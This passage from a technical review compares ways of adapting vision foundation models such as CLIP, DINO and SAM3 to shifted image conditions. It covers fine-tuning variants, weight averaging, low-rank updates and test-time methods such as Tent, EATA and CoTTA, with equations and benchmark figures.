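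Kumar and colleagues prove that, with good pretrained features and a randomly initialized head, this error is present throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. In their experiments, stopping early helped a little. But even when they chose the stopping point using the shifted test sets, which an operator could not do, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

Real networks follow the theory only loosely. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the feature vectors of training-like images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign but is small, probably because real photographs share most of their directions. The theory also doesn't apply to every shift. Fine-tuning beat linear probing on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, both of which closely resemble the training images.

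As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose LP-FT, which trains the head first (linear probing) and then fine-tunes the whole model. In the example above, linear probing leaves no error, so the later fine-tuning does not change the encoder. On the animal photographs, LP-FT moved the feature vectors less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. Its average accuracy was the highest of the three methods, at 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones.

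LP-FT has not worked reliably across studies. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' DomainNet tests, it averaged 60.0%, below linear probing (62.4%) and ordinary fine-tuning (61.5%), and ten points below CLIP with no further training. The two teams used different CLIP encoders and different versions of the dataset, so their results aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for the reversal is that linear probing on sketches replaces CLIP's text prototypes, which already work for all four styles, with a head trained only on sketches.

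### Averaging the old weights with the new

A simpler remedy applies after training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way, starting from its text prototypes as the head, and then mixed the result with the original model:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights, $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight with its counterpart, so the product is one ordinary model that costs no more to run. Their largest CLIP model gave these results:

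| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot ($\alpha = 0$) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned ($\alpha = 1$) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Halfway ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The halfway model beats both original models in every column. When only the head has changed, the reason is fairly clear, because averaging two linear heads is the same as averaging their scores, and the two models make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned head gave the top class a wider lead on ImageNet, while the zero-shot head did so on most shifted sets. The average therefore tends to follow the more accurate model on each dataset.

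That identity no longer holds when all the layers change, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks trained from separate random weights typically gives a network that does no better than guessing. Mixing probably works here because fine-tuning starts at $\theta_0$ and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line back to $\theta_0$. Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact geometry an open problem.

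They also found that two fine-tuning runs with different learning rates ended 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart on shifted images. A team that validates only on ordinary photographs before freezing a model could unknowingly pick the one that does worse on shifted images. Choosing $\alpha$ is less risky, since trying another value requires only another evaluation, and 0.5 was close to the best value in most of their experiments.

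The ImageNet results are still close to those of newer methods. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2021 figures for a mid-sized CLIP model with those of newer methods. WiSE-FT averages 64.4% on four shifted sets, compared with 59.5% for the zero-shot model and 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own method averages 64.6%, and its lead over WiSE-FT is larger on ImageNet itself, at 82.9% against 81.7%. Mixing can also improve a newer method slightly. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), it raised the new method's average on shifted images from 63.2% to 63.5%.

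Mixing can also restore abilities that fine-tuning suppressed. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a large CLIP-type model fine-tuned on 200 kinds of bird. At the halfway point of mixing, its score on other birds, held out of training, rose from 71.6 to 82.3, while its score on the 200 target birds stayed at about 91.

On iWildCam the evidence conflicts. Wortsman and colleagues reported that the halfway model gained 6.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning on shifted images. Morelli and colleagues, using a smaller CLIP model, measured a drop from 35.6 to 30.8, and even the best value, $\alpha = 0.8$, gave only 33.1. Their zero-shot model scores just 11.0 on this task, so half of the mixture comes from a model that can barely do it. That can't fully explain the drop, because Wortsman and colleagues also started from a weak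 zero-shot model. An operator with an unusual task should therefore measure which $\alpha$ works best instead of assuming 0.5.

Morelli and colleagues also offer some support for the feature-distortion account. They compared image vectors before and after training with a similarity score that equals 1 when the two sets have the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall scale. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the score down to 0.40, and mixing raised it to 0.83. They then tried preventing the movement directly, by adding to the training loss a penalty proportional to

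$$\lVert r^{\text{ft}} - r^{0} \rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between an image's vector in the model under training and in the pretrained one. Similarity stayed at 1.00, and the average on the shifted sets was 64.5%, about the same as with WiSE-FT. This plain penalty recovers nearly all the robustness that the more elaborate methods do.

### Training small parts beside frozen weights

Another way to limit the damage is to leave the pretrained weights alone and train small additions inside the encoder. This also saves memory, because the optimizer stores data for fewer parameters. Only the original weights are frozen, so the encoder's output still changes as the additions are trained.

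The most common addition is a low-rank update, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A transformer layer multiplies its input vector by a large matrix $W_0$. LoRA keeps $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{s}{r}\,UV$$

The matrix $V$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, $U$ expands these to the full output width, and $s$ is a fixed scale. Suppose that the layer has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, and that $r = 8$:

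- $W_0$ has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, all frozen.
- $V$ has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 weights, and $U$ has the same number.
- Training therefore adjusts 16,384 weights, or 1.6% of the layer.

$U$ usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, engineers can add $UV$ to $W_0$ and run the layer as before, with no extra computation. LoRA also makes it easy to interpolate between the pretrained and adapted weights. As *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) points out, multiplying the update by $\alpha$ gives exactly the interpolated model. In that paper's video retrieval task, a better training loss helped more than interpolation could.

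An adapter is a small network inserted into a transformer block. It reduces the vector's 1,024 numbers to, say, 64, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to 1,024 and adds it to the original vector. This takes about 131,000 weights. Because the function is nonlinear, engineers can't merge the adapter into the existing matrices, so it stays in the model as a small extra computation.

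Prompts are learned vectors inserted into a model's input. In CLIP's text input, they can replace the words "a photo of a" before each class name, which moves the text prototypes. Correct labels guide this movement, but if every labelled image shows clear weather, the new prototypes will fit clear weather. Visual prompts are inserted alongside the image patches instead and leave the text prototypes unchanged.

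Segmentation of driving scenes needs finer control, because fog may hide the far end of a street and leave the near end sharp. Rein, a method from 2024 for this task, places a set of learned tokens between the layers of a frozen encoder such as DINOv2:

1. It compares each patch's vector with every token in the set.
2. It turns the similarities into weights that sum to one.
3. It uses the weights to mix transformed versions of the tokens into a correction for that patch.
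4. It adds the correction to the patch's vector and passes the result to the next layer.

Each patch determines how strongly each token applies to it, so a patch of road and a patch of pedestrian get different corrections at the same layer. A hundred tokens of 1,024 numbers at each of 24 layers would come to about 2.5 million weights, less than 1% of an encoder with 300 million. After training, the tokens and the rest of the network stay fixed from one image to the next.

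Aminbeidokhti and colleagues recently compared methods on a mid-sized CLIP model, including their own, GMixout. GMixout trains a random tenth of the weights at a time while the others stay at a reference value. At intervals it picks a new tenth and moves the reference partway towards the trained weights.

| Method | Weights trained at a time (millions) | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) | DomainNet, other styles (%) | iWildCam, new cameras (macro-F1) |
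|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 68.2 | 59.1 | 70.1 | 12.7 |
| Linear probing | 0.5 | 77.0 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 24.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.5 | 83.7 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 36.4 |
| LoRA | 8.7 | 83.7 | 59.9 | 69.0 | 35.9 |
| GMixout | 9.0 | 82.8 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 38.4 |

LoRA matches full fine-tuning on ImageNet and nearly matches it on the wildlife cameras. It also avoids most of full fine-tuning's loss of accuracy on DomainNet, but still scores a point below the zero-shot model there. On ImageNet-A it scores 46.6%, compared with 51.6% zero-shot. Training few weights limits how an encoder can change, but the change can still reduce accuracy. GMixout does improve on zero-shot CLIP in all four tests, although the figures come from its designers.

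Image-only encoders have no text prototypes to preserve. The same team trained DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on DomainNet's photographs and tested it on the other styles. A linear head on the frozen encoder reached 38.4%, LoRA 49.8% and GMixout 52.3%. With sketches as the training set, the scores were 45.4%, 52.0% and 53.6%, so a new head alone was not enough for DINO in either case. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have much stronger features and may need less change inside the encoder, but these experiments did not include them.

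### Adapting before launch without labels

Labelling is often the slow part of adapting a model. A company can record hours of video from a new camera in a day and then wait weeks for annotations. *VESSA* (Santos, 2025), a master's thesis from the Federal University of Minas Gerais, adapts visual foundation models with short unlabelled videos, each showing a single object.

VESSA builds on self-distillation, the technique behind DINO. Two copies of the model, a student and a teacher, see different views. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINO gets its views by cropping and recolouring one photograph, whereas VESSA takes them from different frames of the same video, in which the camera has moved and the light may have changed. The supervision comes from the video itself, since both frames show the same object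 and should get similar vectors.

Santos warns that during this training the model may quickly forget what it learned in pretraining unless the engineer tunes the prediction heads carefully and restricts the update with parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA. With those precautions, VESSA improved classification over the unadapted models and earlier adaptation methods. The tests covered DINO, DINOv2 and TIPS, an image-text model from Google, on two collections of object videos, CO3D and MVImageNet.

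The evidence covers objects filmed from several sides, which differ considerably from a street in fog. A short clip contains only the variation that occurs during filming. Two frames taken a second apart in fog are both foggy, so matching them does not teach the model to connect a pedestrian in fog with one in sunshine. To teach that, the operator would need footage of the same thing in both conditions, which is harder to get than video in general.

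Chi, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation*, adapt once, at installation. Their example is a camera that takes a few unlabelled pictures during calibration at a new site. A small network turns these into a prompt for that site, and the system reuses the prompt for every later image. CLIP's encoder stays frozen throughout.

The network learns to do this beforehand, from labelled images of many other sites. In each training round, it receives a few images from one site, produces a prompt, and uses it to classify other images from that site. An extra loss pushes prompts from the same site together and prompts from different sites apart, so that a prompt describes the site rather than the objects in view. Chi and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on five benchmarks. The operator has less to test than with a model that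 keeps changing, but a prompt made in July contains no information about how the site looks under snow.

### Repainting the scene for a robot

All these methods try to make a model tolerate changes in appearance. *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the appearance before the image reaches a small control policy, a network that learns from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images into robot movements. Such policies are fragile, and one that has learned to lift a cube from a table of one colour may fail when the table is a different colour.

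Ding and colleagues put a segmentation model between the camera and the policy. The model, SAM3 (the third version of Segment Anything), uses text prompts to find the robot's gripper and the target object. The system paints each in a fixed colour for its role and makes everything else black. A variant paints the target with estimated depth instead, which gives the policy some information about its shape. As long as the masks are right, the table's colour doesn't change the policy's input.

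SAM3 first needed adapting. In one simulated task, the original model had an IoU of 0.0% on the gripper and 23.9% on the target object. These results came from the familiar setting, so appearance shift did not cause the failure. The team trained LoRA updates in the last four blocks of SAM3's text encoder, using only images from the familiar setting, and froze the result. IoU rose to about 99% for both the gripper and the object, and stayed there under two tabletop colours not used in training.

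In simulation, the team tested each policy in its training setting and in three held-out conditions, with no further adaptation. Depending on the task, the held-out conditions changed the colour of the object or the table, or added clutter. The results table gives success rates averaged over these conditions.

| Task | Camera images, familiar (%) | Camera images, held-out (%) | Fixed colours, held-out (%) | Fixed colours with depth, held-out (%) |
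|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a toy brick | 98.0 | 15.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Close a microwave | 80.7 | 9.8 | 83.6 | 90.9 |
| Open a box | 60.0 | 2.4 | 52.9 | 56.9 |

Removing the background does not explain the whole gain. When the team blacked out the background but kept the original colours of the robot and the target, the robot closed a recoloured microwave 12.7% of the time, compared with 85.3% with fixed colours.

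Tests on a real robot arm compared success rates in a familiar setting with those in two held-out conditions. When the task was to touch a marker, the policy using ordinary camera images fell from 61.7% to 21.7% and 25.0%, while the policy using repainted images fell from 88.3% to 83.3% and 81.7%. When the task was to close a cabinet, the policy using ordinary images fell from 85.0% to 45.0% and 48.3%, while the one using repainted images fell from 81.7% to 78.3% and 75.0%. Each figure is based on 60 attempts, so the advantage of ordinary images in the familiar cabinet setting is only two attempts and means little, but the drops of around 40 points are far too large to be chance.

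The design relies on SAM3, a large pretrained segmentation model, to handle changes in appearance. The experiments test SAM3 only mildly, with new table colours and clutter but no darkness, fog or motion blur. If the mask misses the gripper, the gripper is also missing from the policy's visual input. When one experiment deliberately left the gripper out, success at lifting a cube fell from 98.7% to 7.3%. Repainting also suits only tasks in which colour carries no information once the target has been found, so it would not suit a robot that sorts ripe fruit from unripe.

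### Conditions that nobody foresaw

The main objection to adapting once is that it depends on a list of conditions drawn up before launch. If nobody filmed wildfire smoke, the model is neither trained nor tested on it. Maharana and colleagues' complaint that a frozen model cannot recover from unforeseen conditions applies fully here. Fine-tuning can also make the model perform worse than it did before on kinds of images missing from the training set. In the DomainNet comparison, the original CLIP usually did better than a version fine-tuned on one style and tested on another.

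Supporters can reply that a frozen model can still be replaced. An operator can label a random sample of recent images every week to check accuracy. If accuracy has dropped, the operator can add images of the new condition to the training set and release a new version on a schedule. Each version can start again from the original pretrained weights, so errors from one round of training don't carry over into the next. The old version stays available in case the new one performs worse.

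Such a release is also easy to check, provided that the test includes shifted images, and enough of them. With $n$ independent labelled images and an accuracy of $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 points with 1,000 foggy images and 5.9 points with 100. A company with only 100 images of smoke can therefore detect a severe drop in accuracy, but not a 3-point drop. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them give a much less precise estimate than 1,000 independent images.

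If labelling, training and testing take six weeks and releases come every 13 weeks, scheduled retraining takes an average of 6 + 6.5 = 12.5 weeks to deliver a model trained on a new condition. This delay is acceptable for a wildlife survey, because staff can run the new model on the stored pictures afterwards. A self-driving car has to detect a pedestrian in time to brake, so its operator must restrict where it drives until the new version is ready, or release sooner with less testing. A dust storm that passes in an afternoon is over before anyone has labelled images of it, and only a system that adapts during use could respond in time.

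## The case for updating the model from unlabelled images during use

Some researchers would update a car's vision model during a dust storm, using the thousands of unlabelled images the car records as it drives. One reason is that nobody can list every condition in advance. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light, six cameras and three degrees of dirt on the lens already make 360 combinations. Another reason is that labels come late or never. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model has to make predictions as soon as it receives new data, before anyone can collect and annotate examples.

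Proponents also argue that unlabelled images give the model information about the new conditions. These images are samples from the new $p(x)$, which is all that an appearance shift changes. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, note that a car's camera records the same sandstorm in frame after frame. In their view, standard tests underestimate what models could do in many, though not all, applications, because they treat every image as if it were the first of its kind. Even without labels, the frames show that contrast has dropped and everything has turned brown, but not which brown shape is a pedestrian. Adaptation methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the missing labels.

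### Recalculating the normalization statistics

The simplest method uses no substitute for labels at all. It corrects for the new contrast and brightness inside the network. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch normalization layers, which process each channel (one feature, measured across the image) in two steps:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\,\hat{x} + \beta$$

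Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned weights. Later layers rely on $\hat{x}$ having a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Normalization statistics from clear weather can be wrong for foggy images. Suppose a channel responds to vertical edges, and its activations have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear weather. A pedestrian's outline produces an activation of 9, which normalizes to 2, a strong response. In fog, the mean falls to 3, the standard deviation falls to 0.5, and the outline produces only 4. Normalizing with the clear-weather statistics gives −0.5, a weaker response than average, while using statistics from the foggy images gives 2 again.

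A mean computed from very few images is unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix the test statistics with the training ones:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

The variance follows the same rule. The subscripts $s$ and $t$ stand for source (training) and test, $n$ is the number of test images, and $N$ is the number of images the training statistics count as. With $N = 16$ and 16 test images, the training and test statistics each get half the weight.

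Re-estimating the normalization statistics from batches of eight images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.6% without changing any weights. Using all the images with the same corruption raised it to 50.7%. Networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images did not benefit in the same way. Mean corruption error fell from 66.6 to 56.7 for a network trained only on ImageNet, but only from 51.7 to 51.6 for the same architecture with Instagram pretraining, and it rose from 45.7 to 47.3 for a larger Instagram-pretrained version. Schneider and colleagues suggest that very large training sets may reduce the need for this correction, which supports the case for leaving such models unchanged.

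Most visual foundation models are transformers, where the method cannot be used because layer normalization stores no statistics from training to replace. It computes the mean and standard deviation within each patch's own vector every time the model runs. An update can still change the layer's learned scales and shifts, which make up about 40,000 of the 86 million weights in the image encoder of the mid-sized CLIP model.

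Layer normalization also avoids a weakness of batch normalization. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that batch statistics become misleading when a batch mixes several conditions, contains very few images, or is dominated by one class. Batches dominated by one class are normal in driving video. In experiments in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a ResNet-50 with batch normalization lost a lot of accuracy when it adapted on batches of fewer than eight images, while a transformer with layer normalization stayed stable.

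### Learning from the model's own confidence

Tent, the method that gave Wang and colleagues' paper its name, learns new values for the scales and shifts. The loss is the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

so each step makes the model more confident. The reason for expecting this to help is that confident predictions are more often correct than hesitant ones, even on corrupted images.

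To see what an entropy step does, let $z_k$ be the score of class $k$ before the softmax, called its logit. In CLIP it is the cosine divided by the temperature. The softmax has the derivative $\partial p_j/\partial z_k = p_j(\delta_{jk} - p_k)$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_j (\log p_j + 1)\,p_j(\delta_{jk} - p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

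Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes each logit by an amount proportional to $p_k(\log p_k + H)$. In the earlier example of a pedestrian in fog, the entropy is 0.645 and the pushes are:

| Class | Probability in fog | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (correct) | 0.265 | −0.181 |
| Cyclist (predicted) | 0.721 | +0.230 |
| Car | 0.013 | −0.049 |

The step strengthens the wrong class, "cyclist", whose probability would rise from 0.721 to 0.795 if the logits moved by exactly these amounts. Entropy is the average of $-\log p_k$, weighted by the probabilities, so it can't be smaller than $-\log p_k$ for the top class. The step therefore never lowers the top class's logit. For one image with freely moving logits, minimizing entropy can only confirm the answer that the model already gives.

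Wang and colleagues recognized that a single prediction has this trivial solution. They avoid it by making a whole batch share the parameters that change. Confident images can then correct an uncertain one, as a small example with two classes shows. Let the margin $m$ be the logit for "pedestrian" minus the logit for "cyclist", so that a positive margin means "pedestrian". Suppose that

$$m = \gamma s - 2,$$

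where $s$ measures body shape (positive for pedestrians, negative for cyclists), the −2 is a pull towards "cyclist" caused by haze, and $\gamma$ is a scale shared by all images, starting at 1. With $p$ for the probability of "pedestrian", the push on the margin is $m\,p(1-p)$, and the push on the scale is $s$ times as much.

| Image | Shape signal $s$ | Margin at $\gamma = 1$ | Push on $\gamma$ | Margin at $\gamma = 2.5$ |
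|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrian | 4 | 2 (correct) | +0.840 | 8 (correct) |
| Near cyclist | −3 | −5 (correct) | +0.100 | −9.5 (correct) |
| Distant pedestrian | 1 | −1 (wrong) | −0.197 | 0.5 (correct) |

The pushes add up to +0.743, so the scale grows even though the distant pedestrian pushes it down. After enough small steps the scale passes 2, and the distant pedestrian's margin becomes positive. The model already classified the two near images correctly, and it learned from their shapes to rely more on shape in haze. But the result depends on which images are in the batch. With five such distant pedestrians instead of one, the sum is about −0.04, so the first step shrinks the scale and makes their margins worse.

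Tent predicts the labels of a batch, computes the average entropy of the predictions and takes one gradient step to reduce it. The updated scales and shifts apply from the next batch onward. In networks with batch normalization, Tent also recalculates the normalization statistics. On ImageNet-C, recalculating the statistics alone gave ResNet-50 an error of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. For a segmentation model trained on scenes from a video game and tested on the real streets of Cityscapes, the score rose from 28.8 to 31.4 with recalculated statistics alone and to 35.8 with Tent. In the segmentation test, Tent updated the model first and then predicted again.

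Another experiment supports the idea that the updates capture the condition and not only the individual images. On a 100-class benchmark, Tent's error was 34.2% when it adapted on one set of corrupted images and was tested on another, compared with 37.3% when it adapted on the test images themselves. The separate adaptation set was larger than the test set, and with sets of equal size the two errors were nearly the same.

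Tent does not always help. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers in street photographs, Tent increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which has no obvious change in appearance to correct. Tent updates only a few of the model's weights, and this matters because updating all of them never improved on the unadapted model.

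### Choosing which images to learn from

Since a few misleading images can reverse the step, later methods choose their images more carefully. EATA comes from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. It ignores any image whose entropy $E$ is above a threshold $E_0$ and gives the others the weight

$$w = e^{\,E_0 - E},$$

so that more confident predictions count for more. The threshold is $0.4 \ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

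With the three classes of the fog example, EATA's entropy threshold is 0.44. The foggy pedestrian has an entropy of 0.645, so EATA skips the image and avoids the harmful step. The clear image has an entropy of 0.09 and gets a weight of 1.41. However, the filter misses confident errors. If fog had lowered the pedestrian's cosine to 0.21 instead of 0.23, the model would have predicted "cyclist" with a probability of 0.94 and an entropy of 0.27. EATA would have accepted that image and given it a weight of 1.18.

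EATA's second filter saves computation by skipping images whose prediction is too similar to a running average of the predictions it has already learned from. On ImageNet-C, EATA needed gradients for only about half the images. For ResNet-50 under the heaviest fog, the error was 75.6% without adaptation, 51.5% with new statistics, 42.5% with Tent and 40.1% with EATA. Most of the improvement over Tent comes from the entropy filter. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, it lowered Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and adding the second filter lowered it to 65.0%.

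EATA also limits how far the model can move from the source model, by adding to the loss

$$\beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{o})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{o}$ is the source value of each scale or shift, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\omega_i$ is the importance of that parameter for ordinary images. Before adaptation starts, the method computes $\omega_i$ from the squared gradients on a few hundred unlabelled ordinary images, using the model's own predictions as labels. The penalty is meant to keep the model accurate when the fog lifts. After adapting to corrupted images, EATA stayed close to its original accuracy on clean images, while Tent's accuracy on them fell.

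These gains take time to build up. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the unadapted ResNet-50 gets 2.2% of images right. EATA averaged 14.8% over a stream of 256 images, 27.6% over 10,000 and 35.0% over the full 50,000. Updating the normalization statistics alone gives 15.5% on this corruption, so the learned part of the update had brought no visible gain after 256 images. At ten images a second, a camera takes about 17 minutes to supply 10,000, so the gain seen over that many images could build up during a dust storm that lasts an afternoon, but not during a drive through a tunnel.

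SAR, from the 2023 paper on unstable conditions, starts with the same entropy threshold and adds protection against bad images that pass it. The SAR paper traces failures of Tent to noisy images with very large gradients, which can drive a model to assign every image to one class. Filtering by gradient size directly would be awkward, since the normal size differs between models and corruptions. SAR therefore looks for parameter values at which a large step does little harm. For each batch it:

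1. computes the gradient $g$ of the entropy at the current values $\theta$;
2. moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases entropy fastest, to $\theta + \rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$;
3. computes the gradient again at that point;
4. returns to $\theta$ and takes its step with the second gradient.

This favours flat regions, where nearby parameter values also give low entropy. SAR keeps its updated scales and shifts from batch to batch and tracks a running average of the entropy. If this average falls below a small threshold, the model's predictions have become suspiciously confident across all images, and SAR resets the parameters to those of the source model.

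DeYO, a method from 2024, addresses confident mistakes, which entropy alone can't reveal. It cuts the image into squares, shuffles them, and runs the model again. Shuffling destroys the shape of a person but keeps most colours and textures. If the model gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.94 before shuffling and 0.90 after, the prediction can't depend much on a cyclist's shape, and DeYO skips the image. It updates the model on an image only if the prediction's entropy is low and the probability of the predicted class drops by more than a threshold, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.3 in their CLIP benchmark. Both quantities also affect how much weight the image gets. The loss is still entropy, and the updates still carry over to later images. A prediction based on the wrong shape would pass this test, so the model can still be updated on a wrong prediction when a distant pedestrian resembles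 a cyclist.

### Learning from an averaged teacher

CoTTA appeared in 2022, and Maharana and colleagues trace much of the current interest in continual test-time adaptation to it. It replaces the entropy loss with a student and an averaged teacher, as in the self-distillation that VESSA uses before deployment. Both copies start from the source model, and the method can change all the weights. For each batch:

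1. The teacher predicts a label distribution $q$ for each image. If the source model is unsure about the images, the teacher averages its predictions over many altered copies, for example with different crops and colours.
2. The student takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, which brings its own prediction $p$ closer to $q$.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, $\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$.
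4. A small random share of the student's weights, such as 1%, returns to the source values.

The teacher's prediction is also the system's output. Because the targets come from several views, this loss can correct a wrong prediction, which entropy on a single image can't do. The push on each student logit is $q_k - p_k$. Suppose the altered copies of the foggy image give an average of 0.50 for "pedestrian", 0.47 for "cyclist" and 0.03 for "car". The student has 0.265, 0.721 and 0.013, so the push is +0.235 on "pedestrian" and −0.251 on "cyclist", which moves the student towards the correct class. If the altered copies agreed on "cyclist", the step would reinforce the mistake.

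The other two steps limit the damage from bad targets. A single wrong update to the student changes the teacher by only a thousandth as much. With a restoration rate of 1%, each weight has a 63% chance of being reset to its source value at least once in 100 steps. Old mistakes therefore tend to fade, but so does useful adaptation unless new images renew it. The averaged teacher still follows the student, so it can also drift over a very long stream of images.

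### Updates designed for foundation models

Tent, EATA and SAR were first developed for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* that researchers have since reused these methods' main ideas, such as entropy minimization and pseudo-labels, for models with a text encoder. These models can also be adapted on the text side, where the meaning of the labels is stored.

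Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) updates only a text prompt of four learned vectors, about 2,000 numbers in total, and leaves both CLIP encoders frozen. For each test image it creates 63 altered views, adds the original, and keeps the tenth with the lowest entropy. It then averages the predictions for this set $S$ and takes one gradient step on the entropy of the average:

$$\mathcal{L} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p(y \mid x_i)\right)$$

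Averaging first means the method can correct a wrong answer. If the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.265 from the whole foggy picture but 0.95 and 0.90 from two close crops, the average is 0.705, and the update step strengthens "pedestrian". This works only if the confident views are right. In Huang and colleagues' tests, keeping only the confident views raised accuracy by about 3 points. TPT then restores the original prompt, so it keeps nothing for the next image, and accuracy collapses without this reset.

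Prototype shifting (TPS) uses the same views and loss, but adds a learnable shift directly to each text prototype. With 1,000 classes and 512-dimensional vectors, that makes 512,000 parameters. TPS still takes less compute than TPT because the gradient doesn't have to pass through the text encoder. TPS resets the shifts to zero after every image. Huang and colleagues ran TPS with prototypes built from many templates and from class descriptions written by GPT-4, so part of its advantage over TPT may come from better text rather than the shifts.

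Both methods change the class vectors even though only the image's appearance has changed. Each change lasts for only one prediction, which limits the risk but also prevents earlier foggy images from improving predictions on later ones.

BATCLIP does carry its changes forward. It updates the normalization layers of both encoders, using batches of images and a loss with three parts. The first is the entropy of the predictions. The second groups the images by predicted class and pulls each group's average image vector towards the text prototype of that class. The third pushes these averages apart, which counters the tendency of corrupted images to bunch together in CLIP's vector space. The loss also keeps images and text aligned while both move. However, the labels are more likely to change meaning than with TPT or TPS. If the model mistakes many pedestrians in fog for cyclists, their images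 move the average for "cyclist" towards pedestrians, the text prototype can shift in response, and the shift persists.

ViDA, a method from 2023, needs no text encoder and was tested on DINOv2 and SAM as well as on smaller networks. It places a low-rank adapter and a high-rank adapter beside layers of the image encoder and trains both during use. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, an adapter of rank 1 has 1,536 weights and one of rank 128 has 196,608. The small adapter is meant to have room only for what different conditions have in common, and the large one to have room for the details of the current condition.

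ViDA weights its adapters by running the image several times with random parts of the network switched off. If the predictions vary a lot, it treats the condition as unfamiliar and gives more weight to the high-rank adapter. If they agree, it gives more weight to the low-rank one. The loss follows CoTTA in using targets from an averaged teacher. Both the adapters and the teacher carry over from batch to batch. The method has the same weakness as the entropy filters, because if the model is consistently wrong about pedestrians in fog, its predictions agree and ViDA treats the fog as familiar.

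### Gains on corrupted images

The strongest result in favour of updating a foundation model during use comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran most of these methods in one codebase. They tested the mid-sized CLIP model on ImageNet-C at its highest severity and averaged the results over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | What it updates | Kept for later images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | Nothing | 25.51 |
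| TPT | Prompt | Nothing | 25.55 |
| Tent | Normalization layers | Updated weights | 26.94 |
| TPS | Text prototypes | Nothing | 27.43 |
| BATCLIP | Normalization layers of both encoders | Updated weights | 30.91 |
| SAR | Normalization layers | Updated weights, unless reset | 31.62 |
| DeYO | Normalization layers | Updated weights | 34.98 |

DeYO raises accuracy by 9.5 points without labels. Tent, SAR and DeYO all adjust normalization layers to reduce prediction entropy, so DeYO's 8-point lead over Tent comes mostly from choosing and weighting the images better. BATCLIP, which updates a second encoder, brought a smaller gain. Huang and colleagues explain that normalization-based methods succeed because noise and blur change the low-level statistics of an image, and normalization layers control how the network scales its features. The methods rank differently on other kinds of shift.

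The gains depend on the type of corruption and the encoder. BATCLIP raised accuracy from 37.6% to 43.0% in fog and from 13.4% to 27.5% under elastic distortion, but by less than a percentage point when images were too bright. On the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it lowered average accuracy on corrupted images from 11.3% to 3.2%, probably partly because that encoder uses batch normalization.

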